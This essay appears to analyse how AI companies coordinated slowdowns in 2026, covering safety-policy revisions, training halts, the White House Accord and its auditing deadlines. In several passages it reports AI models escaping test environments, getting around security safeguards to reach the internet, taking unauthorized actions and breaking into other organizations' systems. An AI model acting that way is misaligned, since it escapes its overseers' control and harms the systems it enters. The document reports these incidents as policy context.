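| Version | What Anthropic loosened | What it tightened | Reason it gave for loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Time between tests; fixed safety margin; exception for competitors | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Rushed tests; immature science |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard excludes sophisticated insiders | | Misuse by users is the likelier danger |
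| 3.0, February 2026 | Promise to pause alone | Regular risk reports | Rivals; unclear thresholds; politics |
| 3.2, April 2026 | | The trust can demand outside reviews | |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Fewer staff must receive the full risk report | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts the public report | Sensitive information; growth |

Anthropic mostly loosened rules that took time to follow or could stop a model, and mostly tightened rules about disclosure. The competitor clause began as an emergency exception in 2023 and became a central reason for the policy's design in 2026, which fits drift. But the reasons Anthropic gives for the 2024 changes concern the quality of its tests and seem plausible. Considering only learning and competition also leaves out a third possible motive, the burden of compliance. Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers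 in the same month it first had to meet that standard, so the approaching burden may have mattered more than any rival or any discovery about risk.

Drift in one company's standards can spread even if no other company sets out to copy it. Barkett and colleagues note that where no mature standard exists, industry practice becomes the baseline. Google DeepMind's framework partly relies on that baseline, since it accepts security that matches that of similar models. If a competitor's standards slipped a little with each release, Google DeepMind could lower its own without breaking its rules, and the next company looking for a benchmark would find two companies with lower standards instead of one.

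## The calls to slow down in 2026 and what companies then did

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, each said they would support a pause in AI development, but only if all major developers stopped together. According to Fudan University's summary of one lab's report, a lab that stops alone falls behind technically and commercially without achieving much for safety, so labs in several countries would have to stop at the same time, in a way that others could verify.

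A company that declares support for such a pause gives up nothing until its rivals agree, and if every company sets the same condition, none has to stop. This looks like strategic delay, because the first company to pause takes the risk of finding out how customers and investors react and whether the extra time makes its models safer, while the others can learn this without pausing. But the companies said they feared falling behind, which is a separate reason to wait. A company that only wanted to learn would follow once a rival's pause had gone well, while one that needs everybody to stop would keep waiting.

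In late July, more than 1,100 employees of the leading labs, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), critics quickly objected that the industry was asking the government to stop work that the companies could stop themselves.

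### Training halts after the summer's incidents

Two companies then paused some of their training. Heath (2026) reported on August 18, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) links this pause to two late-July incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. In September, OpenAI also halted training of its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

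Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic waited for the rest of the industry. A company that sees its own model escape raises its estimate of its own expected loss, and a halt of a few weeks sets it back far less than the open-ended pause the companies had been discussing. Each halt therefore looks like a response to the company's own evidence. Anthropic may still have found it easier to disclose its halt because OpenAI's was already public.

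### The essay of September 12

On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that gave two reasons for slowing down. First, he wrote that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. His second reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about their dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

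Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access whatever its rivals did, but it left the limits on pace to a joint agreement.

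Anthropic's conditional promises to delay require evidence about its rivals, and evaluators inside every company could supply much of it. If only Anthropic lets evaluators in, Anthropic gets no evidence about its rivals, though they learn about Anthropic.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the times of the replies.

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Amodei publishes the essay |
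| About 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and its AI business, formerly xAI, writes "Dario is right" |
| 12:30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agrees on the need to pace the frontier |
| 7 p.m. | Hassabis calls the direction correct but says the details need work |

Altman also promised to let in evaluators. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

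### Why four companies agreed in nine hours

Musk's endorsement is the best evidence that companies copied a first mover. He had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but he endorsed this one within about an hour. A social media post doesn't commit a company to anything, though, so his reply shows at most that he was willing to agree publicly. The essay had less influence on Altman's agreement. OpenAI had halted training in August, and the day before the essay appeared, Altman told *Fortune* that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work.

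Common shocks explain why the companies were ready to agree by September. All of them knew about the break-in at Hugging Face. The researcher Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the threat AI poses to humanity. Legislators were urging the Speaker of the House to keep it in session and act on AI. But these events can't explain why the four statements came on the same Saturday. The essay probably determined the date.

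The companies may also have feared a harsher law. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI, and the midterm elections were 51 days away. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. This would explain why companies that had not announced a safety halt of their own joined in. It explains Anthropic's later conduct less well, since in November Amodei asked for mandatory testing and wanted states to be free to go beyond any federal law.

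There is no public evidence that the four agreed on their statements beforehand, though their staff had cooperated on the July petition. Planning a joint slowdown could expose companies to antitrust claims, which gives them a reason to keep any private talks quiet or to negotiate through public essays instead. Hassabis's remark about the details suggests the four had no finished deal.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
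|---|---|
| Copying Amodei | Internal messages show that the others had no plans to speak; companies without incidents later take the same costly steps |
| Common shocks | Decisions to slow down predate September 12; each company's measures address the summer's failures |
| Fear of a harsher law | Companies lobby against binding rules, and their interest fades when bills stall |
| Private contact | Rivals received drafts of the essay or met in the days before |

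The public record so far best supports common shocks as the explanation for the halts. Both companies known to have halted training had serious incidents beforehand. If copying were the main cause, at least one other company would probably have announced a halt by now.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as one page long and deliberately light. The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Amodei called it only "a start". David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, presented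 it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety.

The Accord initially had no dates. After the companies met the government's AI task force on December 3, the White House announced several, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | Each company's commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
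| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have independent board members check whether the company is keeping to the Accord |

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That almost describes what went wrong in July, as one would expect of rules that follow a common shock.

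The commitments remain voluntary, and the Accord sets no date by which auditors must finish, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't settle who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from stricter requirements, but the question is fair. In the nuclear industry, inspectors could report a bad plant to a regulator with the power to close it. The Accord's auditors have no comparable regulator to report to, and the companies that hire them can choose lenient ones.

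If all six companies hire auditors in the last week of December, the timing will reveal little about whether they influence each other, as was true of the rush of safety frameworks before the Paris summit. What the auditors may see and whether anyone publishes their findings will be more informative, because the deadlines don't determine either. Even a thorough audit would not limit how fast companies develop AI, which is why Gan's model predicts that the Accord could make AI safer without slowing the race.

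### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei announced the first major delay that was not a response to an incident. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) says that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the long initial stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better secure its model weights and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Amodei said Anthropic would postpone training further if necessary. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause alone, but it remained free to do so.

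Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei sees this as a small first step toward a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The burden is modest, since Anthropic's researchers can presumably keep using the previous model in the meantime.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees are moving from teams that improve model capabilities to safety-related work. According to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It has also begun working with embedded evaluators.

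Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic leads by three months, the delay uses up almost half its lead. The effect on the world is probably smaller, because rivals can keep training their own models in the meantime. A delay can therefore do little directly to reduce the danger, and its main value would be persuading others to delay as well.

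How rivals respond to Anthropic's pretraining pause depends on whether they believe it is real. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would now use its chips for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that somebody inside the company would expose it. A third pointed to the researchers Anthropic was moving to safety work, which is harder to explain as part of a normal schedule. The embedded evaluators could settle the question if they have seen the original training plan and are free to report on it.

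The announcement came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The offering had raised $81 billion, and Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, calls it the largest on record. By then the news could not reduce the amount raised, but it could still affect the share price.

### What the other companies have done

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay on the same day as Amodei. They proposed limiting how far AI may surpass human intelligence and raising that limit as safety methods improve. Yicai reports that under this proposal, developers would have to prove that they have adequate safeguards before AI crosses each new capability threshold. This resembles an industry-wide if-then commitment. OpenAI also wrote that its September halt hurt its competitive position, and companies that were waiting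 to see how a rival's pause went now have that account.

The proposals are much less developed than the agreement that they are needed. Altman has explained to OpenAI's employees three options that the industry has discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find it hard to slow down, and harder still to get all the leading developers to agree on how to do so together.

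| Company | Statements about slowing down | Acts by December 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed joint limits and a law | Halted some training in the summer; let in evaluators; delayed its next model; moved staff to safety |
| OpenAI | Agreed; proposed a rising limit on AI's abilities | Halted frontier training; put off its stock market listing; signed the Accord |
| Google | Hassabis endorsed the direction | Signed the Accord |
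| xAI | Musk endorsed the essay | Signed the Accord |
| Meta | Backed the Accord's layers of auditing | Signed the Accord |

Anthropic signed the Accord too. Google, Meta and xAI have not announced a halt or delay comparable to Anthropic's or OpenAI's. They may have slowed some work without announcing it, and they have had less than a week to respond to Anthropic's latest step. But OpenAI's halt became public in August, more than three months ago, and none of the three is known to have followed. That is what one would expect of companies that would slow down only if everyone did.

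Even OpenAI's record is mixed. On the day it signed the Accord, it presented new products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. Basu also recounts a *New York Times* report from that day that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal warnings months before its models started breaking into other organizations' systems. OpenAI was delaying its stock market listing in the name of safety, but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. A company can make a real sacrifice for safety and still compete hard in other ways.

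### Regulatory capture and self-regulation

Some critics think the leading companies want rules that protect them from competitors, which economists call regulatory capture. On September 12, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the calls to slow down were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

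Anthropic's delay partly meets this challenge, since no law required it. Amodei's proposals for legislation also differ from what a company seeking protection would usually want. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei opposes a broad federal override of state laws and doesn't want compliance with AI legislation to shield companies from lawsuits. Still, strict testing requirements could be easier for Anthropic to meet than for a smaller developer, so Anthropic could benefit even if Amodei is sincere. Sacks's test is also weaker than it sounds, because a company that fears losing ground to its rivals would ask for a common rule and hesitate to slow down alone even if it had no interest in excluding anyone.

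Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition for market share creates terrible incentives but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it. In his November essay, Amodei comes partway to Karpf's position by proposing that government agencies, or organizations they license, carry out the mandatory tests. The Accord lets companies choose their own auditors.

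### The race with China

Sacks and others in Silicon Valley also argue that a slowdown would let China catch up, because Chinese developers are not having the same debate. Amodei concedes much of this, writing in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, since otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. By his estimate, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay by every American developer would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. They could do this a few times at most, unless export controls on chips widened the gap or China slowed down too.

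Amodei therefore wants to keep the export controls while seeking agreements with China. He thinks the easiest agreement to reach would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which may help both sides learn from accidents but doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

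The objection is stronger against a long pause than against a short delay. A two-week test uses up little of the lead. Better security for model weights also uses up little of it, and makes it harder for a rival state to catch up by stealing a model.

### Leading and racing at once

Mowshowitz mainly criticizes Anthropic for doing too little. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. He defends staying at the front because he thinks a leader has more influence over others in the race to the top on safety, but he admits that a leader also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate", so he thinks it isn't worth drawing others into both that race and the race to build more capable AI, particularly since Amodei concedes that a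 company can also set an example from second place.

Amodei describes one way rivals come to follow a company's practices. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is an example of the approval motive, and it could spread the use of evaluators or risk reports even if no company believed in them. Amodei names neither the practices nor the companies, so outsiders can't check how often this happens.

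Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but sees a flaw in it. Candidates who want to work at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is known for, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care. A few polite applicants could then lead an industry to adopt a practice, much as diners can follow the first two couples into a restaurant. If companies later learned that few recruits cared, they would have little reason to keep the practice.
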